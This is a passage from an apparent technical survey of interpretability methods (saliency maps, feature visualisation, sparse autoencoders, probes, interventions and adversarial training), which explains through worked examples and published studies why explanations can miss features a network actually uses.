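Medical images can contain shortcuts that are harder to locate. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may affect the same pixels that show the bone, so a map that highlighted the hip would look reassuring even if the network was relying on the scanner. A better check is to test such a network on images in which fractures are equally common for every scanner.

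The cases compare as follows:

| Feature | Visible? | In one place? | Did explanations reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag on horse photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes, although nobody expected it |
| Hospital tag on X-rays | Yes | Yes | Partly, with false alarms |
| Trigger patch in a photograph | Yes | Yes | Roughly, when the image contained it |
| Wood grain and other styles | Yes | No | No, when people had to guess it from synthesised images |
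| Blurred background | Barely | No | Hardly |
| Class missing from the training data | No | No | No |

### From planted artefacts to fragile patterns

Researchers choose planted artefacts they can describe and locate, and most of these predict the label almost perfectly. Naturally occurring fragile patterns have none of these advantages. Even the faintest dimming that Zhou and colleagues tried changed the brightness at the centre by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255 for adversarial changes. A method that finds a watermark may therefore miss a fragile pattern, and there is little reason to expect a method to find faint artefacts if it misses clear ones that were planted.

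Casper and colleagues are more cautious about failures. They used only 12 triggers and multiple-choice questions, so a tool that fails there may still be useful elsewhere. Other tests are even less realistic. *AttributionLab* (2023) evaluates attribution methods in fully synthetic settings, which makes the right answer certain, but acknowledges that these settings may seem primitive compared with real data and networks.

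The experiments also do not show that smoothing or other explanation priors caused the failures. On the hand X-rays, the plain gradient missed the blur without any such prior, scoring 0.21, and SmoothGrad, which averages over noise, scored almost the same at 0.20. The experiments support the broad claim that explanations can omit features a model uses, but they hardly test the mechanism that Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

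A closer test would plant a fragile pattern. The random-target photographs that Ilyas and colleagues made nearly do this, and the researchers know exactly how each pixel was altered. But the alterations can cover the whole photograph. Zhou and colleagues scored heat maps by the share of total pixel importance that falls in the altered region. If the whole photograph is altered, every map would get 100%, whatever it showed. A fair test would have to measure whether the explanation shows the pattern itself, and a score for each pixel's importance may be the wrong format for showing it.

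## Do methods that read internal activations miss features too?

A single unit inside a network may represent a pattern that covers a whole photograph. Methods that read activations could therefore show features that heat maps miss, but they lose features in other ways. Images synthesised to represent a class produce different activations in most of a network's layers from those produced by photographs of that class. Summaries of activations keep whatever varies most, which may not be what determines the output. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for language models, leave out information that the model uses. The most direct test of whether a network uses a feature is to change an activation and measure the output, but someone has to find the feature first.

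### Do synthesised images stand in for photographs?

Feature visualisation synthesises an image for a unit, and people take that image to show what the unit responds to in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Don't trust your eyes*, using Inception-V1, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. They chose units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. If the synthesised image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

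For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two photographs from the same class, for two photographs from different classes, and for a photograph and a synthesised image of its class. They then rescaled the results so that pairs of photographs from the same class scored 1 and pairs from different classes scored 0. A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they drew ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for each.

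In the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised images scored about 0, meaning that a synthesised image of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthesised image may have unusual colours and textures, which would explain differences in the earliest layers. But they expected similarity in the middle layers, where units respond to more complex patterns.

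Synthesised images look unlike any photograph, but ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain their low scores. The researchers tested this with NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing produced more similar activations than a synthesised image and a photograph of its class. However, synthesised images may be much stranger to the network than NINCO photographs.

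The test shows that the network uses partly different processing to classify the two kinds of image as "cat", but it does not identify the features of real cats that the synthesised image leaves out. A good score would not establish which feature a unit responds to either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic synthesised image of a cow on grass would pass the test, although the unit does not respond to the cow.

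### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Suppose a perfect search found the inputs that activate a unit most and least, and we knew the activation for both. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well this information would predict the unit's activation for any other input.

Take two units that each have two inputs between 0 and 1:

- The first computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂).
- The second computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂).

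Both units have their highest value, 1, at (1, 0) and their lowest value, 0, at (0, 1), so their visualisations are identical. But the first unit depends almost entirely on x₁ and the second almost entirely on x₂. For the input (1, 1), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The visualisation shows that high x₁ and low x₂ activate the unit, but not which of the two matters more.

If you always guess that the activation for a new image is halfway between the lowest and highest values, you are never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no rule for predicting the activation from a feature visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. This remains true if we know that the network was the best fit to some set of data, or that its output never falls as an input rises. For any rule and any such function, another function of the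 same type has the same visualisation, and the rule is wrong about it by at least half the range. No rule can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest value. Of the function types they examined, the visualisation fully determines only constant functions and linear functions of a single input.

These are worst cases, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often trained networks resemble them. They cite experiments in which people used visualisations to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs activates a unit more. The task was easier because the photographs produced extremely high or low activations, and people did better still with real photographs that activate the unit than with synthesised images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about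 it.

An explanation prior can sometimes help here. If the search subtracts the squared distance from mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5), the best image is (0.95, 0.45) for the first unit and (0.55, 0.05) for the second. These images show which input matters more to each unit.

### Large activations and decisive ones

Researchers can also record a layer's activations for many real inputs and summarise them. Principal component analysis, a standard method, keeps the directions along which the activations vary most and discards the rest, so it can discard directions that the network uses.

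Suppose a layer has two units with activations 10s and 0.5t, where s and t are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The next layer uses only the second unit and outputs "dog" when that unit is positive. The variances are 100 and 0.25, so a summary that keeps only the first unit explains 100/100.25, or 99.75%, of the variance. But if the next layer receives this summary instead of the full activations, its outputs match the original ones only half the time, which is no better than chance.

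The size of an activation may also be a poor measure of how visible a pattern is to people. The earlier two-input classifier computes x₁ + 40x₂, where x₂ is the faint, fragile input. Its hidden layer could hold x₁ and x₂, with the last layer multiplying x₂ by 40. The fragile input would then account for 0.6% of the variance in the hidden layer. If the hidden layer instead held x₁ and 40x₂, the fragile input would account for 91%. The classifier's output is the same in both cases, but a summary of the largest activations would omit the fragile input in the first case and include it in the second. Reading activations can therefore reveal a pattern that nobody can see in a photograph, although people would still have to work out what the pattern is.

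### Easy and hard features

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tests whether training produces such imbalances. The researchers trained networks to report several features of each input through separate outputs, so they knew that each feature mattered to the network's behaviour.

In the basic experiment, each input was a row of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The other 27 digits were noise. The two features were independent, and the networks learned to predict both perfectly on new inputs.

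The easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard feature explained only around 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later essay on these experiments. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, a network's outputs for the easy feature were still perfect, but its outputs for the hard feature were no better than chance until they kept at least four. Adding more easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

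The gap in explained variance arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads it over many directions. When the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every combination of its four digits, the gap disappeared. They could do this only because they knew which digits mattered. Rare features also explained less variance than common ones. A feature present in 10% of inputs explained less than an equally difficult one present in 50%.

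Lampinen and colleagues also trained image classifiers to name the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial pictures. Colour dominated the final pooling layer in plain convolutional networks, while shape dominated it in ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers. Yet colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest in both kinds of network. When each picture had three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, both kinds represented simple properties more strongly than comparisons, but this imbalance had almost vanished by the last hidden layer. The bias therefore does not always favour easy features, and a researcher cannot correct for it simply by giving those features less weight.

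These pictures were much simpler than photographs. Lampinen and colleagues cite research by Thomas Fel and others, which found that simpler features also tended to matter more to the decisions of ResNets trained on ImageNet, although complex features still contributed. If this is typical, the largest activations are a reasonable place to start looking for the features a classifier uses, but smaller ones are worth checking too.

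Treating all directions as equally important would not solve the problem. The simple network has only two outputs, so only two dimensions of its last hidden layer affect its answers. According to the 2025 essay, ignoring variance would add a lot of noise to the analysis.

### More features than dimensions

Another difficulty is that single units often respond to several unrelated features. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on superposition.

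A layer with two units can store three features along directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, measuring the activations along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero then gives the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. This interference does little harm if features rarely occur together. But each unit carries several features, so looking at units one by one is misleading.

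A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features again. It is a second network that takes in a layer's activations x, converts them into a much longer list of values h, called latents, and uses the latents to rebuild the activations:

h = σ(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. The function σ sets most latents to zero. Training minimises

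loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty on h)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty is usually the sum of the latents' sizes or the number of nonzero latents, and λ sets its weight. Some versions keep only a fixed number of the largest latents and need no penalty. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each latent and give it a name, such as "starts with S".

The loss does not include the original network's output, so it gives no extra weight to a small activation that determines the answer. The layer with activations (10s, 0.5t) shows the effect when λ = 1 and the penalty is on the sum of the latents' sizes. If s already has its own latents and we add one for t = +1 with value a, the new latent leaves a squared error of (0.5 − a)² and adds a penalty of a, for a total of 0.25 + a². This total is smallest when a = 0, so the loss is lower without the latent. The latents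 for s stay active, with a value of 9.5 instead of 10. Lampinen and colleagues warned in 2024 that the squared error would create a bias towards features with high variance.

An autoencoder could lower the loss further by learning one latent for each of the four combinations of s and t. That would preserve t, but all four latents would mostly reflect s, and a person naming them might not notice t.

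### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Most tests of sparse autoencoders use language models. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct (x − x̂). They used published autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

The remainder is not random. A linear function of the original activations predicted between 15% and 72% of its variance, depending on the autoencoder, and large autoencoders mostly failed on the same words as small ones.

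Engels and colleagues tested whether the model uses the remainder. They replaced the activations in one layer of Gemma 2 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which made the model worse at predicting text. They then added back either the linearly predictable part of the remainder or the rest. Adding back either part recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to the part's size. This is good evidence that the autoencoder left out information the model uses. The experiment doesn't identify the missing features, and because its results are averaged over many words, it could miss a small part of the remainder that is decisive for only a few of them.

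Larger autoencoders leave a smaller remainder. But in the two middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the part of the remainder that is not linearly predictable stayed about the same size when they used larger autoencoders with the same number of active latents. Choosing the latents with a more powerful search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed this part. A new autoencoder trained on this part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part. Engels and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable part does not consist mainly of features that a larger autoencoder would capture, though this depends on trends in the autoencoders they had.

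### A latent that ignores "short"

A feature can also disappear from the list of named latents but remain in the reconstruction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that this happens when one feature always accompanies another, as "starts with S" accompanies the word "short".

Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and each have a strength of 1. An autoencoder with a latent for each feature has to activate both on "short", so their sizes add up to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activations with a value of √2 (about 1.41). This lowers the penalty, so training favours a "short" latent that has absorbed "starts with S" and a separate "starts with S" latent that stays at zero on this word.

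Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder learned one latent for each feature when the features occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

They then asked a version of Gemma 2 for the first letters of words and examined its internal activations. One latent responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short", which activated a different latent. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first's, but the second latent was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed about as much.

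Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's choice of first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" feature, even though it did not appear under its own name in the list of active latents. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and warn that it matters most when people rely on a latent to detect something like bias or deception.

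### Simple probes and random directions

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a named feature from a network's activations. Chanin and colleagues trained probes to predict the first letters of words and compared them with the best-matching autoencoder latents. No autoencoder did as well as the probes. Autoencoders with few active latents missed many words, while those with many active latents produced more false positives.

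The comparison favours the probes because they are trained on the correct letters, while an autoencoder has to find the feature without labels. But someone has to specify a feature before training a probe for it, so probes cannot find features that nobody has thought of.

A successful probe also shows only that a network represents a feature, not that it uses the feature. In the experiment with 32 digits, Lampinen and colleagues could predict the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of a network that had not yet been trained. A failed probe doesn't prove that a feature is absent, either. The 2025 essay mentions homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Such a system uses information that no simple classifier could read. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for most purposes, so trained networks are unlikely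 to resemble it closely, but it shows that probes are not guaranteed to find every feature a system uses.

Comparisons with random baselines also cast doubt on the usual scores for sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. A description may therefore accurately predict when a latent is active even though the latent is not a feature the network uses. Shi and colleagues also report that the recovered features have been useful for detecting concepts and changing behaviour in particular settings, but this does not show that the features give a complete account of the network.

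### SHAP scores for latents

An autoencoder has thousands of latents, so researchers need a way to find those that matter to a given answer. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP and other attribution methods on GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents on one of the model's layers.

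Researchers trained probes on a language model's latents to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each latent's importance to the probes. Then they changed the latents one at a time in the model and measured how much each change shifted its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

Over 116 latents, the rank correlation between the SHAP scores and the sizes of these effects was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural probe. The scores did not reliably predict whether a latent pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". But for the neural probe, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them has found what the model uses.

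The effects come from the language model, which may use the latents differently from the probes, so the low correlations do not prove that SHAP explained the probes badly. They show the risk of treating an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the model it reads. The results come from one model, one layer and one task.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They measured how often the scores ranked a latent whose activation had changed above one whose activation had not, where chance is 0.5. SHAP reached 0.79 when they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, but only 0.52 when they deleted the one emotional word. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. Similarly, the heat maps that Zhou and colleagues tested often failed to show that the absence of a watermark mattered.

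### Changing the activations

An intervention changes an activation, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and measures the output. This separates features that a network uses from those it only represents. In the layer with activations (10s, 0.5t), a probe can recover both s and t perfectly. Changing the first unit from 10 to −10 leaves the answer the same, while changing the second from 0.5 to −0.5 reverses it. The network therefore uses t but not s, although s accounts for almost all of the variance.

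Lampinen and colleagues did the same with a network that had learned both the easy and the hard feature. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the expected activations with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This reversed the network's answers about one feature on every test input without affecting its answers about the other, unless they made an extremely large change to the hard feature. The hard feature, which took up less variance, could be reversed with smaller changes than the easy one, and the researchers suggest that this might also affect how robust each feature is.

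Redundancy is one of several reasons interventions can mislead. If a network outputs the larger of two activations and both are 1, setting either to zero changes nothing. Someone who tested them separately would conclude that the network uses neither, but setting both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Very strong interventions can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a network adds two activations, each normally between −1 and 1, and outputs "yes" when the sum is positive. Setting the first to 10 always produces "yes", and setting it to −10 always produces "no". This makes the first activation look like the only cause of the output, although the second matters just as much on ordinary inputs. Lampinen and colleagues warn in a 2025 essay that a strong change to one feature can overwhelm the others like this.

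An intervention may also create activations that never occur otherwise. In the layer with activations (10s, 0.5t), the second unit is always 0.5 or −0.5, so setting it to zero tests the network in a state it doesn't normally reach, much as grey dots do in a deletion test. Copying the unit's value from another input keeps that value normal, but its combination with the other activations may still be unusual.

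Replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changes the model's output even before anyone edits a latent. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore compared each edited reconstruction with an unedited one. This isolates the effect of the edit, but in a model that has already lost whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Chanin and colleagues added that missing part back, so the model's output stayed the same until they changed a latent.

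A more basic limitation is that researchers usually choose what to change using the same tools whose omissions they want to detect. If principal component analysis discards t, researchers won't think to test it. Interventions on s and every other feature in the summary may give clear results even though the account of the network is incomplete. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend in the 2025 essay that researchers describe a network's behaviour as completely as possible and check whether the features they have found account for all of it.

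Such a check can reveal an omission before anyone has identified the missing feature. Replacing (10s, 0.5t) with a summary that contains only s reduces the answers to chance, so something important must be missing. But the check must include inputs on which the missing feature matters. Lampinen and colleagues cite research on simplified language-processing networks, which kept only the top principal components of some internal signals. These networks behaved correctly on familiar inputs but failed on harder ones. In ordinary photographs, an image classifier's visible and fragile features usually indicate the same class, so a summary that omits the fragile ones could also pass the check. The omission should be easier to detect on photographs altered to fool the original classifier, because a summary without the fragile features should not reproduce the classifier's mistakes.

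## Does training a more robust or more interpretable model solve the problem?

The methods examined so far explain a network without changing it. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that explanations can be both readable and faithful only if the network is trained not to rely on fragile patterns. Adversarial training makes gradients far more readable, but it usually lowers accuracy, and the improved explanations describe the new model rather than the original. A more recent approach trains a language model to pass its output through named concepts. This makes the last step of the computation exactly explainable, though a concept with a sensible name can still include a fragile pattern.

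### Training against an adversary

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how wrong the model is on an input x with label y. Adversarial training, as Ilyas and colleagues set it out, minimises the loss after the worst permitted change:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The maximum is over a set Δ of small changes δ. In practice, a program takes a batch of training images, follows the gradient to find a small change to each that raises the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. It repeats this throughout training, so the changes are always computed against the current version of the model.

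In the earlier two-input example, ordinary training gives the visible input x₁ a weight of 1 and the faint input x₂ a weight of 40. If the adversary can shift each input by 0.2, the shift reverses x₂'s connection with the class, so the best weight for x₂ is zero.

With a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the shift only halves the mean of x₂, from 0.1 to 0.05. The best weights are then 0.95 and 20, so the model still relies heavily on the faint input. Adversarial training therefore removes reliance on patterns that are fragile under the chosen limit, but a pattern that people can't see may survive if the limit is too low. A visible shortcut, such as a hospital tag, may survive any limit that leaves it legible.

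### The gradient-alignment theorem

Ilyas and colleagues also proved that robust training can make gradients more readable in a simple model. Each class follows a bell curve, with mean +μ or −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. The classifier fits these curves to the data and outputs the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ for an input x, so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. A person would expect an explanation to show roughly the direction of μ, which points from one class mean towards the other.

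Robust training leaves the mean unchanged but makes the classifier treat the inputs as noisier than they are. When the inputs vary independently, an input with variance s gets the learned variance

s′ = s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ falls as the adversary gets stronger. Inputs with little noise are affected most. With λ = 200, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.05, the variance of x₂ rises from 0.0025 to 0.01, while that of x₁ rises only from 1 to 1.01. The weights change from 1 and 40 to 0.99 and 10.

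The cosine of the angle between the gradient and μ measures how well they align. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In this example it rises from 0.12 to 0.20. With a much stronger adversary (λ = 10), the weights would be 0.84 and 0.85 and the cosine would be 0.77.

The theorem compares worst cases, meaning the lowest cosine that any μ can produce. This minimum is 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the largest variance along any direction divided by the smallest. Robust training lowers κ, here from 400 to 101 at λ = 200, which raises the minimum from 0.10 to 0.20.

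But the classifier in the theorem is linear, so its gradient faithfully represents its weights both before and after robust training. The gradient (1, 40) correctly shows that the classifier depends mostly on x₂. Robust training brings the gradient closer to what people expect to see, because the classifier now depends more on what people look at. The theorem therefore concerns plausibility, and it doesn't cover deep networks, where faithfulness is in doubt.

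### Recognisable images without a prior

Deep networks show a similar effect. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom and others from the same group searched for images whose activations in a robust network match those of a photograph, without any smoothness penalty. The resulting images looked like the photograph, whereas the same search in a standard network tends to produce an image that still looks like its starting point. Increasing the activation of a single unit in a robust network also produced recognisable patterns without the usual constraints.

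Robust training answers part of the complaint about explanation priors. If the search that produces a picture has no penalty for unnatural images, such a penalty can't explain why the picture looks natural. The preference for natural-looking features now enters during training, and Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as a prior on the features a classifier learns. Unlike a prior added to the search, this one changes what the model uses and not only what people see. The picture can still be incomplete, because two units that weight their inputs very differently can have the same most activating image.

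*Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes an explanation for why some models have readable gradients. Natural photographs make up a tiny part of all possible images, so most small changes to a photograph just add speckle, while some produce another plausible photograph, for example by lengthening a dog's ear. If a model's output hardly responds to the speckle, a property called off-manifold robustness, then its gradient must consist mainly of the plausible changes and will look like part of a photograph.

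They proved this link and found that off-manifold robustness occurred together with readable gradients in models trained in several ways, including adversarial training. Too much robustness also harmed both accuracy and readability, because the model stopped responding to changes that matter. On this account, adversarial training is one way of getting readable gradients, and their readability depends on which input changes the model is insensitive to.

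### A readable gradient can still mislead

A classifier that is robust to small changes in a photograph of a dog may have almost no gradient there. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), small changes around x = 2 don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero, even though the output depends only on x. Adversarial training encourages this flattening near the training examples. The small gradient that remains might outline the dog clearly and still poorly predict how the output would change if someone altered the dog substantially.

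An explanation can also be readable because of a part of the logits that plays no role in the decision. The shared function that Srinivas and Fleuret described could produce either a clear outline or noise.

There is better evidence that robust models' gradients are more faithful in practice. On BlockMNIST images, where only the digit mattered, robust models' gradients highlighted the digit alone. They also scored better than standard models' gradients on DiffROAR. These tests did not rely on how good the gradients looked to people, but they covered only a few datasets and model designs.

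Even a perfect explanation of a robust model does not explain the standard model. Suppose a hospital uses the standard two-input classifier and its engineers train a robust version to find out how it works. The explanation will correctly identify x₁ as the only input the robust model uses, but the classifier in use still gets 80% of its typical score from x₂. Robust training helps the hospital only if it is willing to use the robust model.

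### What robustness costs

In the example, that switch lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1% on ordinary inputs, and raises it from 8% to 78.8% when an adversary shifts each input by 0.2. The medical-image classifiers in Mouton and colleagues (2026) lost 2 to 12 percentage points of accuracy.

For language models, the accuracy lost through adversarial training can depend on the task. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained GPT-2 Small further on a billion tokens of text, once normally and six times against an adversary that altered the numerical vectors representing the tokens. In one test, the models had to complete a sentence with the name of whichever of two people should receive something. All seven models were between 99.4% and 99.6% accurate.

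The other test gave the model a starting year and scored the probability it put on later years minus the probability it put on other years. The ordinary model scored 0.671, and the robust one that Elimadi chose for the main comparison scored 0.442. Across the seven models, the score generally fell as robustness rose. A single test that shows no drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that robustness doesn't reduce performance in general.

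A robust classifier isn't necessarily less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile one. Whether real photographs are like this depends on how much of their predictive information is only in fragile patterns.

### Training for stable explanations

Another approach is to train the model to keep its explanations stable. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) penalised models whose explanation maps changed under small alterations to the image. Their argument starts with maps whose scores add up to the class's logit. Suppose a photograph has logits of 5 for "monkey" and 1 for "fish". To make "fish" win, an adversary must close the gap of 4 by lowering one logit, raising the other, or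 both. Since each map's scores add up to its logit, the total change across the two maps must be at least 4.

If a model's two maps can't change that much, the model can't be fooled on this photograph. Boopathy and colleagues report that training on this principle made classification robust on three image collections and outperformed adversarial training, especially against large alterations. This links robustness to stable explanations, but a stable explanation can still omit a feature the model uses. For example, the scores for a model that outputs min(x₁, x₂) can add up correctly and change smoothly while giving x₂ no credit.

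### Do robust models hold fewer features?

Adversarial training changes a network's activations as well as its gradients, and researchers disagree about how. The answer affects how many features an explanation would have to cover.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of Goodfire, argues that superposition, in which features have overlapping directions, is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Suppose one feature overlaps with 64 others by 0.25 each. An adversary who pushes each of the 64 by 0.01 moves the input a distance of only 0.08, but changes the measured strength of the first feature by 64 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.16. Pushing that feature directly by 0.08 would change its strength by only 0.08.

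If most attacks work this way, the faint pattern in an adversarial photograph may be a combination of small changes to many ordinary features that together activate the network's ear detector, rather than a separate feature. An explanation that identified an ear would then correctly describe what the network detected but not what was in the photograph. This would weaken the case that explanations hide separate features unfamiliar to people, but it wouldn't eliminate that case, because classifiers can learn from the fine detail of unaltered photographs.

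Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks represent more features when each feature appears less often, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared. Adversarial vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average overlap between features was about twice as large in standard networks as in robust ones.

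Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so for ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four versions of ResNet18, one standard and three increasingly robust. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks better. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and can think of no other explanation. But activations concentrated in a few directions may also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not features overlap, and Elimadi found such a concentration in the robust versions of GPT-2 Small. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change superposition in a real network, so the ImageNet result can't show that superposition causes vulnerability there.

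Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different result with a different measure. They train a sparse autoencoder, calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation, and define the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the amount of superposition. In toy networks where the true value is known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

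The experiments used several network designs, including ResNet-18, trained on images of handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. When the task was easy and the network had spare capacity, adversarial training increased the number of effective features while making the network more robust. When the task was hard or the network was small, the number fell. A network can therefore become more robust while its superposition increases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the amount of superposition determines how vulnerable it is to attack.

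The findings may be compatible for hard tasks, since Gorton and Lewis saw a reduction on ImageNet, which is much harder than recognising digits. The arrangement of the features may also matter more than their number. Gorton and Lewis noticed that robust toy networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

The new measure also has a weakness, because it weights features by how active they are. Two latents with equal shares of the activity count as 2 effective features, but shares of 95% and 5% count as 1.2, even if the smaller one decides the output. A change in F therefore doesn't show how many features an explanation would have to include to cover everything the network uses.

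### Which features do robust models drop?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to identify the features that adversarial training removes. He used the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis, but before training he multiplied the values of 30 "robust" features by 6 and those of the other 70 "fragile" features by 0.2. At all four levels of sparsity tested, adversarially trained networks dropped all 70 fragile features and none of the robust ones. Ordinary networks dropped no features at the two highest levels of sparsity.

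The design makes this perfect match close to inevitable. The adversary could move each input by 10% of the average input's size. At the highest sparsity tested, that is a distance of about 0.9 by a rough calculation, while a fragile feature never exceeds 0.2. Because the adversary's change could be several times larger than any fragile feature, keeping these features would help a network little.

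The toy network also has no classes to predict. Its fragile features are merely small, whereas Ilyas and colleagues defined fragile features by how they relate to a label. Elimadi calls his version an approximation and wants tests on real networks. The experiment does show a plausible mechanism for the drop in superposition, since a network with fewer features to store needs less overlap between them. But the experiment can't explain why Bereska and colleagues found more features after adversarial training on easy tasks.

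### Are robust models easier to take apart?

Fewer or tidier features would be of practical use if they made a network's computation easier to describe. Elimadi's experiment with GPT-2 Small tested this by looking for circuits, small sets of connections that reproduce a behaviour on their own. For the task with two names, he ranked all 32,491 connections by their estimated importance and kept the top k. The rest got the values they have when the two names are swapped. The faithfulness of the circuit is

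F(k) = (score of circuit − score with names swapped) / (normal score − score with names swapped)

A circuit that fully reproduces the behaviour scores 1, or 100%. The table shows the smallest number of connections, among the sizes he tried, that reached each level:

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
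| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model also looked simpler by other measures. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error, and 1,196 latents were active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 in the standard model. But its circuit was smaller only when Elimadi required high faithfulness, so activations that are easier to reconstruct and use fewer latents don't reliably indicate a simpler computation.

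The bottom rows show how much a short explanation would leave out. A thousand connections reproduce at least 85% of the behaviour in the standard model and at least 90% in the robust one. Reaching 95% takes 16,000 connections in the standard model but only 2,000 in the robust one. A short explanation of the standard model would therefore omit many small contributions. Nobody has shown that these contributions come from fragile features, and even 2,000 connections are far too many to read. The advantage held for the other robust models that qualified and for a second collection of text, but the matched comparison covers only one behaviour in one small, old model.

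### Building the explanation into the model

An inherently interpretable model computes its output through parts that are meant to serve as the explanation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe one such model, Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. They work for Guide Labs, which built the model. One of them, Julius Adebayo, led the scrambling tests of saliency maps.

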